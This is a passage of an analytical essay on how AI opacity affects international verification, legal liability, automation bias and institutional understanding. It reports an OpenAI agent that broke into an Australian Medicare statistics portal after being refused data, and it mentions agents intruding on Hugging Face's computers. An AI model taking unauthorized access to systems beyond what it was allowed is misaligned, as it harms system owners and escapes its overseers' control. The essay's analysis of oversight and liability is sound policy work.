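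The first reactions from China and the United States were discouraging. The Anthropic CEO's essay also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, the state-backed Global Times called it an attempt to hold China back. President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown and said that whoever wins in AI wins overall. Export controls make chips easier to track by keeping them in fewer countries, but they also complicate verification by giving China a reason to hide the chips it has.

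Later that month Trump and President Xi Jinping nevertheless agreed to hold regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the talks would take place by November. The White House calls the subject of the talks "super intelligence", while the Chinese government calls it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). China's foreign ministry said that it respects the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

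*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state agency Sputnik on 11 November, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two countries to use the new dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. That could eventually help with the second claim, since inspectors can't apply a test that the two sides haven't agreed on. But an exchange of practices doesn't commit either country to test anything, and neither has agreed to admit inspectors. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

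The companies have since made more detailed proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined US legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. He still opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A national law could nonetheless prepare for a treaty, because inspectors checking Anthropic and OpenAI would develop methods that other countries could examine and adopt.

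Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. One likely reason to use the channel is that an AI agent from one country has gained unauthorized access to computers in the other.

A government can send such a warning without understanding the model, but explaining the incident is harder. If an American company's agent shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing would want to know whether somebody had ordered the shutdown, somebody had trained the model to cause it, or nobody had intended it. Company records might show whether somebody ordered it. Determining whether somebody trained the model to do it is harder. Even the Hugging Face investigation, carried out inside OpenAI, did not establish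 how the agents' behavior arose in training.

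## Establishing liability for harm caused by an opaque model

Courts face a similar problem when a model injures someone, although the injured person doesn't have to explain everything the model did. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a patient to take twice the safe dose of a medicine, and she ends up in hospital. To win damages for negligence, she generally has to prove that the company owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her a foreseeable injury. Under strict product liability, she has to prove a defect in the product instead of a breach, so it doesn't matter how careful the company was.

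### What a claimant can prove without reading the model

A model's opacity hardly affects whether a claimant can establish duty or damage. A company that advises patients about medicines owes them a duty of care regardless of how its software works, and hospital records show the injury.

To prove a breach, the patient needs evidence of what people at the company did, such as which tests they ran and whether they limited the doses the chatbot could name. Tschider points out in *Humans Outside the Loop* that people control the choices behind every AI product, from selecting the data to testing and tuning. The company holds the records of those choices, so its secrecy is usually a bigger obstacle than the model's opacity. Opacity matters when the company ran sensible tests and still missed the fault. The patient must then show that a careful company would have found it, and the company can reply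 that no test finds every fault in a neural network.

A defect can be easier to prove when the output alone reveals it. If a model recommends twice the safe dose of a drug, the recommendation is dangerous whatever happened inside the network. But if a hiring tool rejects one qualified applicant, that rejection alone doesn't show a defect, and the applicant needs to see how the tool treated many others.

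*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida, shows that a claim can proceed on the basis of a product's visible features. A mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 the judge let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not the ideas the chatbot expressed. Identifying the missing age check didn't require examining the model. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the design had caused the death.

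### Intent and foreseeability

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argued that opacity would make two of the most common tests in American law, intent and causation, fail. Courts judge people's intentions from emails, testimony and cross-examination, and a neural network provides no equivalent evidence. If a firm tells a trading program to maximize profit, for example, the program might learn to manipulate the market. A claim of manipulation generally requires a purpose of influencing prices. The firm would have no such purpose, and in Bathaee's view a program has no intent, so neither would meet the test.

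A case about hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, partly supports this. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, said that Workday's screening tools had led employers to reject him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read the application. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him pursue a claim of disparate impact, which alleges that the tools rejected protected groups disproportionately, whatever anyone intended. He reached this stage without access to the model, though he would need data about other applicants to win. Lawmakers can therefore avoid much of the problem with intent by writing rules about effects or precautions.

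Bathaee's argument about foreseeability is less convincing. He reasons that if a system's creator cannot foresee its effects, a reasonable person cannot either, so negligence claims will fail. But a claimant usually has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. A pharmacy can foresee that its chatbot will sometimes name a wrong dose, even if nobody can predict which question will trigger the error. Since the Hugging Face attack, developers can hardly claim that an agent breaking into someone else's computers is unforeseeable.

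Huberman warns that harm from machines that learn may not be traceable to any wrongful act by a designer, manufacturer or user. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, thinks that talk of unexplainable machines distracts from the bigger difficulty that so many people contribute to the harm. In the pharmacy example, one company may have trained the model, another may have adapted it, and the pharmacy may have written its instructions. Contracts and logs can often show who did what, even if nobody can interpret the weights.

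### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

Even a sound model makes some dangerous mistakes, so the patient has to show that the defect caused this one. Suppose a sound model gives 2 harmful answers per million and the defective model gives 5. If $r_0$ is the rate without the defect and $r_1$ the rate with it, the share of harmful answers that the defect accounts for is

$$\frac{r_1-r_0}{r_1}=\frac{5-2}{5}=60\%.$$

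A patient harmed by the defective model can then say that the defect more likely than not caused her injury. If the defect had raised the rate from 2 to only 3, the share would be one third, and she would lose. In general, the defect has to more than double the rate.

This rule gives odd results over many cases. In 10 million answers, the model with a rate of 5 per million harms 50 patients. All 50 can win, although 20 of them would have been harmed anyway. The model with a rate of 3 per million harms 30 patients, and all of them lose, although the defect caused the harm to 10 of them. A court could avoid both results by awarding each patient 60% of the damages in the first case and 33% in the second.

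Such low rates are also hard to measure. If experts ran each version 10 million times and counted 20 and 50 harmful answers, the 95% range for the share would stretch from about 33% to 76%. They would need more than 50 million runs of each version to bring the whole range above 50%. A civil court doesn't require that much certainty, but the company's lawyers would surely use the width of the range to dispute the estimate.

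Experts can get much better evidence by rerunning the model on the patient's own conversation with the suspected cause removed. Nobody can do this with a person who fell ill after taking a drug. Suppose the experts suspect an instruction that the pharmacy added. If the model names the dangerous dose in 400 of 1,000 reruns with the instruction and in 20 without it, the instruction accounts for 95% of the dangerous answers to that question.

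How easily experts can rerun the model without a suspected cause depends on the cause. Deleting an instruction takes seconds. If they suspect some of the training documents, they may have to train the model again without them, which is expensive, and the two models can differ for other reasons. Interpretability could help by identifying a pattern in the activations that experts can suppress instead, provided that they check whether suppressing it disturbs anything else. Experts also can't rerun what people did, such as the patient's decision to trust the chatbot or the user's side of the months of conversation in the *Garcia* case.

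They also need the model as it was at the time, a snapshot whose value Bathaee stresses. He calls a system a weak black box if experts can roughly rank the factors it relies on, and a strong one if they cannot analyze it even afterward. By this definition most of today's language models are probably weak black boxes, because anyone with the saved weights and the original conversation can change the input and see how the output changes. If the model has been deleted, experts cannot run these tests, and it is in effect a strong black box.

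### What European law now offers

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer strictly liable for defects. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still cover earlier ones. Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive helps them prove the defect and the causal link.

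| Difficulty for the claimant | Help from the court | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is in the company's hands | An order to disclose it, once the claim is plausible | Only what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets |
| The evidence is too technical to follow | An order to present it in an easily understandable way | Only if the cost and effort are proportionate |
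| The company fails to disclose evidence | A presumption that the product is defective | The company can rebut it |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | A presumption that the product is defective | The company can rebut it |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult | A presumption of a defect, a causal link or both | The claimant must show that what the court presumes is likely, and the company can rebut it |

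Chesterman notes in *AI's "Black Box" Problem* that court-ordered disclosure and expert witnesses are not enough for systems nobody can explain. The directive addresses such systems with its presumption for excessively difficult cases. The presumption's value will depend on how courts interpret "likely". If they take it to mean a probability above 50%, the presumption would add little in countries where that is already the standard of proof, but it would help more in countries where judges expect near certainty.

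The directive also prevents a company from reducing its liability by pointing out that someone else contributed to the harm. If a defective filter lets a criminal get help with an attack, the criminal's part doesn't excuse the developer, though the victim still has to prove that the filter was defective.

But only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. Someone wrongly rejected by a hiring tool cannot claim for that under these rules. The rules also exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a business, which may include some open-weight models.

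The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, it would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in cases of damage caused by an AI system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims based on fault still depend on each country's law.

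### Laws that require reasons

Some laws give people a right to an explanation whether or not they sue. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on one such right in case C-203/22. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the company claims trade secrets, it has to show them to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see.

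In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. The regulation that implements the act requires those reasons to be factors the lender actually used, and telling an applicant that their score was too low isn't enough. The rules don't forbid opaque models, but they make no exception for them, so a lender that can't find out why its model refused someone can't lawfully deny credit on that basis.

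Both laws require much less than a full understanding of the network. A lender can change one fact at a time in an application, such as income or the number of late payments, and see when the decision changes. The resulting explanation can still mislead. Bathaee points out that a factor such as employment may decide one case and make no difference in another, depending on the rest of the file. Interpretability could show whether the stated reason was the one the model used.

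### The Medicare portal

In a recent breach in Australia, much of the difficulty in establishing liability comes from sources other than opacity. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password and took public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

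OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it. It emailed an address meant for tips from the public, where officials noticed the message about 36 hours later.

| Gap | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Nobody predicted that the agent would break in after a refusal | Opacity |
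| OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach | Poor monitoring of what its agents did |
| Australia could not repair the portal for another 29 days | Late disclosure |
| Australian officials missed the break-in, and at first the email | Their own monitoring |
| Outsiders do not know what in training made the agent ignore a refusal | Opacity, and limited access to the training records |

OpenAI could have shortened both of its delays without understanding the model any better. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer told a parliamentary hearing that an alarm now goes off when a model in testing uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said the alarm had allowed OpenAI to inform the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours.

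Australia would have struggled to win substantial damages even with prompt notice and a readable model. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister calls the impact relatively minor. The problem Bathaee described also arose in criminal law, since OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, but also that the police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the legal question remains untested.

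On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the case. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ* describes a possible new offense, which would apply when a model does harm that its developer failed to take reasonable measures to prevent. Prosecutors would have to prove what the developer neglected to do, and neither its intentions nor the model's would matter. The government also plans to make companies report such incidents. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says that telling the authorities is currently voluntary and that OpenAI and Anthropic would welcome a reporting law. None of this is law yet. The recommendation on reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only to "consider" making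 it mandatory, and the government intends to introduce its bill in 2027.

### Whether the threat of damages prevents catastrophe

If companies have to pay for the harm their models do, they should take more care. But a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a precaution lowers the probability of a harm by $\Delta p$, claimants win with probability $q$, the harm costs $H$, and the company has assets $A$. On average the precaution saves the company

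$$\Delta p \times q \times \min(H, A).$$

A hypothetical company has $500 billion in assets and could cause a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. A $1 billion precaution would cut the probability of the catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%, which is worth $5 billion to society. But the company can lose at most its assets, so if claimants would win 40% of the time, the precaution would save it only $100 million in expected damages. If better interpretability raised their chance of winning to 90%, the precaution would save the company $225 million, which is still far less than it costs. After the worst catastrophes, there might also be no courts left to hear the claims.

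With smaller harms, better proof can change the company's decision. Suppose a failure would cost the company $100 million if claimants won, and a $300,000 precaution would cut the probability of failure from 1% to 0.5%. If claimants win 40% of the time, the precaution saves the company $200,000 on average, which is less than it costs. If better proof raises their success rate to 90%, it saves $450,000 and is worth buying. Interpretability therefore makes liability a better deterrent mainly for harms that a company could afford to pay for. This may still reduce the risk of catastrophe if the same precautions prevent both kinds of harm. A monitor that stops agents from breaking into computers might do so.

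Governments could require developers to buy insurance so that victims are compensated even if the developer is insolvent. The EU directive only suggests that member states may use compensation schemes when a liable company is insolvent. Such a scheme helps victims, but it deters developers only if the riskier ones pay more into it. Damages are least effective against the gradual loss of human understanding, because it rarely gives any one person an injury to sue over.

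Bathaee opposes strict liability as a general rule for AI, partly because developers can't take precautions against effects they can't predict, and partly because only large companies could bear the risk. The second reason has some merit, but developers can take precautions, such as giving an agent fewer permissions or releasing a model to fewer people, without predicting a particular failure. Bathaee accepts that strict liability may suit the most dangerous uses. He would hold companies liable for careless testing and deployment of other systems that act on their own, with a lower threshold for liability when the system is opaque. He would also let courts treat blind reliance on a system that nobody understands as possible evidence of recklessness.

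That last idea addresses the danger that developers could use ignorance as a defense. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so a company can't benefit from refusing to look for defects. But if no existing method could have found a model's hidden goal, the developer may have a defense because neural networks are opaque. Each new method of inspection would narrow this defense, including for models already in use, because the test also covers the time a product remains under the manufacturer's control. Member states can remove the defense for particular kinds of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

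Developers may also avoid inspecting their models because a warning from a probe could later become evidence against them. Australia may reduce this incentive, since companies that report incidents promptly should get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics. The European Union's disclosure rule covers only evidence that a company still has, so a developer that never saved the version that caused the harm may have nothing to disclose. The victim would then have to rely on the presumption for excessively difficult cases. Lawmakers could address this by requiring developers to keep the weights and logs after any serious incident, which would cost little more than the storage.

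## Keeping institutions understandable when AI makes the decisions

An institution can stop understanding its own decisions without injuring anyone in particular, which leaves nobody with grounds to sue. Suppose a public office uses a model to decide who gets help with rent. The model makes fewer mistakes than the staff, so they check its decisions less and less. Five years later, refusals in one town double, and nobody in the office can explain why.

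Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that changes like this across the economy, culture and government could permanently end people's influence over all three. In their view, these systems have served people fairly well mostly because they depended on people. Governments, for example, need citizens to pay taxes, and they need officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI takes over the work, these systems will depend less on people, and the whole system can drift away from what people want even if each model does what its owner asked.

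### How an office loses its understanding

In a single office, the process has four steps. Opacity matters much more for some of them than for others.

| Step | What can cause it without opacity | What opacity adds |
|---|---|---|
| A model outperforms the staff, and the office lets it decide | Lower costs, faster decisions and pressure from competitors | Nothing, and it may slow delegation where the law requires reasons |
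| The staff stop practicing | Nobody pays people to do work that a model already does | A little, because staff can't learn from a method they can't see |
| Nobody records reasons in human terms | There are too many decisions to write up | A lot, because even an office that wants the real reasons can't get them |
| Those in charge can't contest or repair the process | They lack skilled staff, good records or access to the supplier's system | A lot, when the fault is inside the model |

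Results in medicine already show why an institution might delegate decisions to AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians who could consult a language model and 74% for those who couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The trial didn't involve treating patients, but a hospital manager who saw only the scores might conclude that the physician was the weak part of the team.

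Staff can lose their skills even before a model takes over. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to stop training people for a task once they think a model will soon do it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin on programmers learning a new software library. Those who used AI ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding errors, and on average they weren't significantly faster. Weaker evidence comes from an Anthropic study of 2,000 Claude users, which Zvi summarizes in his newsletter. The users' sense of their own capabilities dipped slightly over six months, particularly among young adults, but the study was observational and can't show that Claude was the cause.

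Opacity matters most when an institution wants to know why its AI made a decision. In *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain says people take on "intellectual debt" when they use an answer without knowing why it works. Aspirin, for example, dates from 1897, but scientists didn't explain how it works until 1995. One danger is that nobody can predict how an unexplained system will handle unusual cases. MIT students altered a photo of a cat so slightly that it looked unchanged, and Google's image software identified it as guacamole with complete confidence. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), Zittrain wants people to worry about AI that gets things right as well as AI that fails. That makes sense, because an institution has little reason to look for explanations while the answers are good.

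People have often lived comfortably with intellectual debt, which means relying on something that works without knowing why. The newsletter Hyperdimensional points out that people knew steam engines worked long before they knew why, and that studying the engines led to thermodynamics. Aspirin was also used long before anyone could explain it, but the molecule has stayed the same, so people have been able to build up a century of experience with it. An office may replace its AI model every few months, and then much of what the staff learned about the old model's mistakes no longer applies.

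The larger prediction of disempowerment also depends on how far AI advances. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, says they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while models still needed help with hard cases, institutions would have to keep some skilled people, but they could still lose much of their understanding of routine work, which today's models already do well enough.

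### Four tasks for the people in charge

An office that wants to keep understanding its decisions has four regular tasks:

1. **Log reasons.** For each decision, the office saves the data, the model version, the stated reason and the name of whoever accepted it. Staff then test some of the stated reasons by changing one fact at a time, as a lender can with a loan application.
2. **Sample cases.** Staff review a random selection in full, including decisions nobody complained about.
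3. **Keep people able to do the work.** Staff decide some cases themselves before they see the model's answer.
4. **Rehearse without the model.** The office switches the model off for a day and measures how many cases the staff can decide, how long they take and how many they get wrong.

Sampling finds less than people tend to expect. Suppose the office makes 100,000 decisions a month and staff review 2% of them, or 2,000. If a fault affects 20 cases, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is

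$$1-(1-0.02)^{20} \approx 33\%.$$

The reviewer must also recognize the decision as wrong. If reviewers miss half of the faulty decisions they read, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 18%. A single wrong decision may look like a one-off mistake, and the chance that the sample contains two or more of the 20 is about 6%.

Staff would have to review about 10,900 cases a month for a 90% chance of seeing the fault at least once that month. At 15 minutes each, that would take more than 2,700 hours a month, up from 500. If the office keeps reviewing 2% of cases and the fault continues at the same rate, the reviewed cases will almost certainly include at least one with the fault within a year. By the end of that year, the fault will have affected 240 people.

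Interpretability could make the sampling much more efficient. Suppose a tool flagged 1,000 of the month's decisions because the model had relied on an unusual factor, and all 20 faulty cases were among them. Staff could read all 1,000 in half the time they now spend on the random sample. They would still need some random reviews, because the tool could miss a fault that looks normal inside the model.

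Bodkin and colleagues propose an audit for companies that use AI to develop AI, to check whether people there still understand their work. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to a training method, and questions the people responsible for it, who have to answer without help from AI. If they can't explain it, work on it stops until they can, and a team that fails repeatedly can lose its permission to release anything. To pass, the team needs deep knowledge of the design, what the code does and how they produced it. They don't have to explain what happens inside the model, so they could pass without any advance in interpretability. The proposal still needs a trial, and a team under pressure might learn to prepare for the interview without understanding the work.

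All these tasks cost money every month, but an office that does them may see no benefit for years. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that don't. They see limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because the more such limits cost, the harder people will try to get around them.

### Whether people catch a model's mistakes

All of these tasks depend on people being able to tell when a decision they review is wrong. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it, give reason to doubt that they can. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how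 often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, which is an argument for keeping people in practice, but even the most experienced got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions and chose the error rate, so the figures don't predict how often radiologists would follow a real product's mistakes.

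Results from ordinary practice are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in clinics, where researchers could do little better than chance at telling from physicians' notes which physicians had received the chatbot's help. The physicians evidently weren't copying the chatbot, though this doesn't show that they would have caught its mistakes.

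According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), designers can reduce overreliance mainly by making people consider the evidence for themselves or by explaining the system so that people know when to trust it. Better interpretability would mainly help with explanations, so it matters whether explanations reduce overreliance.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis by itself, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more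 often than those who saw only a diagnosis. The list gave no clear improvement over working alone.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures cast doubt on their conclusion that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning followed the model 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% for those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Those who saw the list followed its wrong first suggestion 80% of the time. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. The reasoning group still did better after the researchers adjusted for this, but not when the researchers looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format. The reasoning may therefore have helped mostly because it made radiologists more likely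 to accept good advice.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of AI decisions don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long written explanations if they sound plausible, without checking the logic. According to *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when a decision is right but the explanation is flawed, most people try to reconcile the two instead of doubting the decision.

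Changing how an AI system words its advice can sometimes help people more than explaining the system does. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased AI system recommended an action, they chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the system's advice described the case without recommending an action, their decisions stayed unbiased, and making this change did not require looking inside the model.

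None of these experiments tested an explanation taken from a model's activations. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, but that text may not describe how it reached its diagnosis. A more faithful explanation would give a careful reader better evidence, but it wouldn't make people read more carefully when they're in a hurry.

### When people can read the rules and still don't check

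If opacity were the main reason people lose control of systems, they should keep control of the ones they can read. Code is a good test because a programmer can read it whether a person or a model wrote it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI within a year. The paper measures output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before adding them. Its data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

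The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues more cautiously attribute a 46% increase to AI, based on how each developer's output changed after they started using it, relative to coworkers in the same months. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

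| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

For every 1,000 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 3,100 by the end. The number with no human review rose from about 110 to about 990, a ninefold increase. Reviewers had too much to read; they hadn't become lazy, since more pull requests received written comments than before.

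The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. That is good for the company's customers, but it removes the most obvious reason to restore human review. These measures can't detect slower damage, such as code that nobody on the staff knows how to repair. The company had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may change more slowly.

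Even people who review code often rely on AI to understand it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. The people who build the models at AI companies have the same problem. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore", and an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that a person supervises, corrects and approves what Claude does. Bodkin and colleagues note that this definition doesn't require the person to understand the work.

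Institutions were losing their understanding of software long before language models, even though people could read its code. Zittrain describes a routine update to the Royal Bank of Scotland's payment software in 2012 that left millions of customers unable to withdraw money, make payments or check their balances. The bank took days to work out what had gone wrong. Zittrain blames technical debt, the complexity that builds up when people keep making quick changes to a system. Many banks still depend on programs in COBOL, a language from the 1960s that most universities no longer teach.

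Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a rule that a schoolchild could check. The government used automated comparisons with tax records to claim back welfare payments. It spread each person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated any mismatch with the income they had reported as a sign of overpayment. Suppose a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits. Averaging gave her an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, so she appeared to owe money and had to prove that she didn't.

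Officials didn't need interpretability to find this fault, because they already had the explanation and failed to act on it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averaging, as a royal commission later established. The scheme went ahead anyway and continued despite years of complaints until a court case in 2019, after which the government agreed to refund more than 700 million dollars.

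The readable rule did help once the case reached court, because anyone could see why the debts were wrong. If an opaque model had produced them, each person might have had to show how it treated thousands of others. The case suggests that a readable system is easier to challenge, but that officials may still ignore a fault until someone forces them to deal with it.

### How much interpretability could help

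Better interpretability could give an office the real reasons for a decision, direct its reviewers to suspicious cases and help engineers repair a faulty model, all of which would substantially help people who want to contest a decision. But the model would still be faster and cheaper than the staff, and interpretability wouldn't give people practice or more hours for review. In the software company and in Robodebt, people could already read what they needed to, and oversight still weakened or failed. These cases show that cost, speed and a lack of will are enough to cause serious harm, though not how much worse opacity would have made it. On this evidence, interpretability addresses the smaller part of erosion.

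Better tools for explaining a model's decisions could encourage institutions to delegate more to it. Suppose an office lets a model make 30% of its decisions and can't explain 80% of those, so unexplained model decisions make up 24% of the total. A better tool reduces the 80% to 50%. If the office then lets the model make 60% of its decisions, the unexplained share of the total rises to 30%. That share would fall below the original 24% only if the office delegated less than 48% of its decisions.

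Nobody has measured whether institutions respond this way, but it seems likely. Amodei gave the example that opacity keeps models out of mortgage decisions, and experiments suggest that written explanations can make people trust a model more than they should. Researchers could test this by giving some offices a model with accurate explanations and others the same model without them, then tracking for several years how much each office delegates and how well its staff perform in rehearsals. Until then, a cautious office could delegate more decisions only while rehearsals show that its staff can still do the work without the model.

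## Governing AI as opaque people and organizations are governed

The rent office could never trace a decision through a human official's brain either, and no single person knows everything that happens in a large company. Societies still govern people and companies with background checks, audits, courts and rules about who may sign what. If these methods also work on AI, opacity matters much less than Amodei believes. Governments could then make catastrophe less likely by building better institutions, even if neural networks stayed as opaque as they are now.

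*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) gives this view some support. Törnberg argues that the behavior of a population of AI agents depends on the institutions that govern it as well as on the individual models, which researchers have mostly focused on. He proposes testing this by placing matched populations of agents under different rules.

### How well people know their own reasons

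People can explain their own choices, but *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collected evidence that these explanations are often wrong. In one study, 52 passersby in a store judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked.

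Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their decisions by guessing at plausible causes, not by observing how they decided, and that these guesses are right when the real cause is obvious. In one study, 86% of readers said that a passage about a messy crib had made a story more moving, although removing it made no detectable difference. People who had read the story without the passage made almost the same mistake when they predicted its effect, so the readers' reports contained little that an outsider couldn't have guessed.

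The evidence is limited, partly because Nisbett and Wilson picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because psychologists cite it constantly but no research program continues its work. Critics who reanalyzed a related study found that people did have some access to their reasons. Still, the studies make it hard to treat an official's stated reasons as a reliable record of how they decided.

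### Whether AI faces a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics demand more of machines than anyone demands of people. A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search for a precedent to justify it, and appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness is credible. Zerilli and colleagues think an AI system should give the kind of reasons people give. For example, an insurer's model might tell a driver that she would have paid the lowest price if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. They think the standard should depend on how much is at stake and be the same for people and machines, though they would accept a stricter one for AI if it became far more accurate and fair than people.

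Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think the double standard arises because people wrongly believe they understand human decisions, and so worry less about them (reported in Young 2022).

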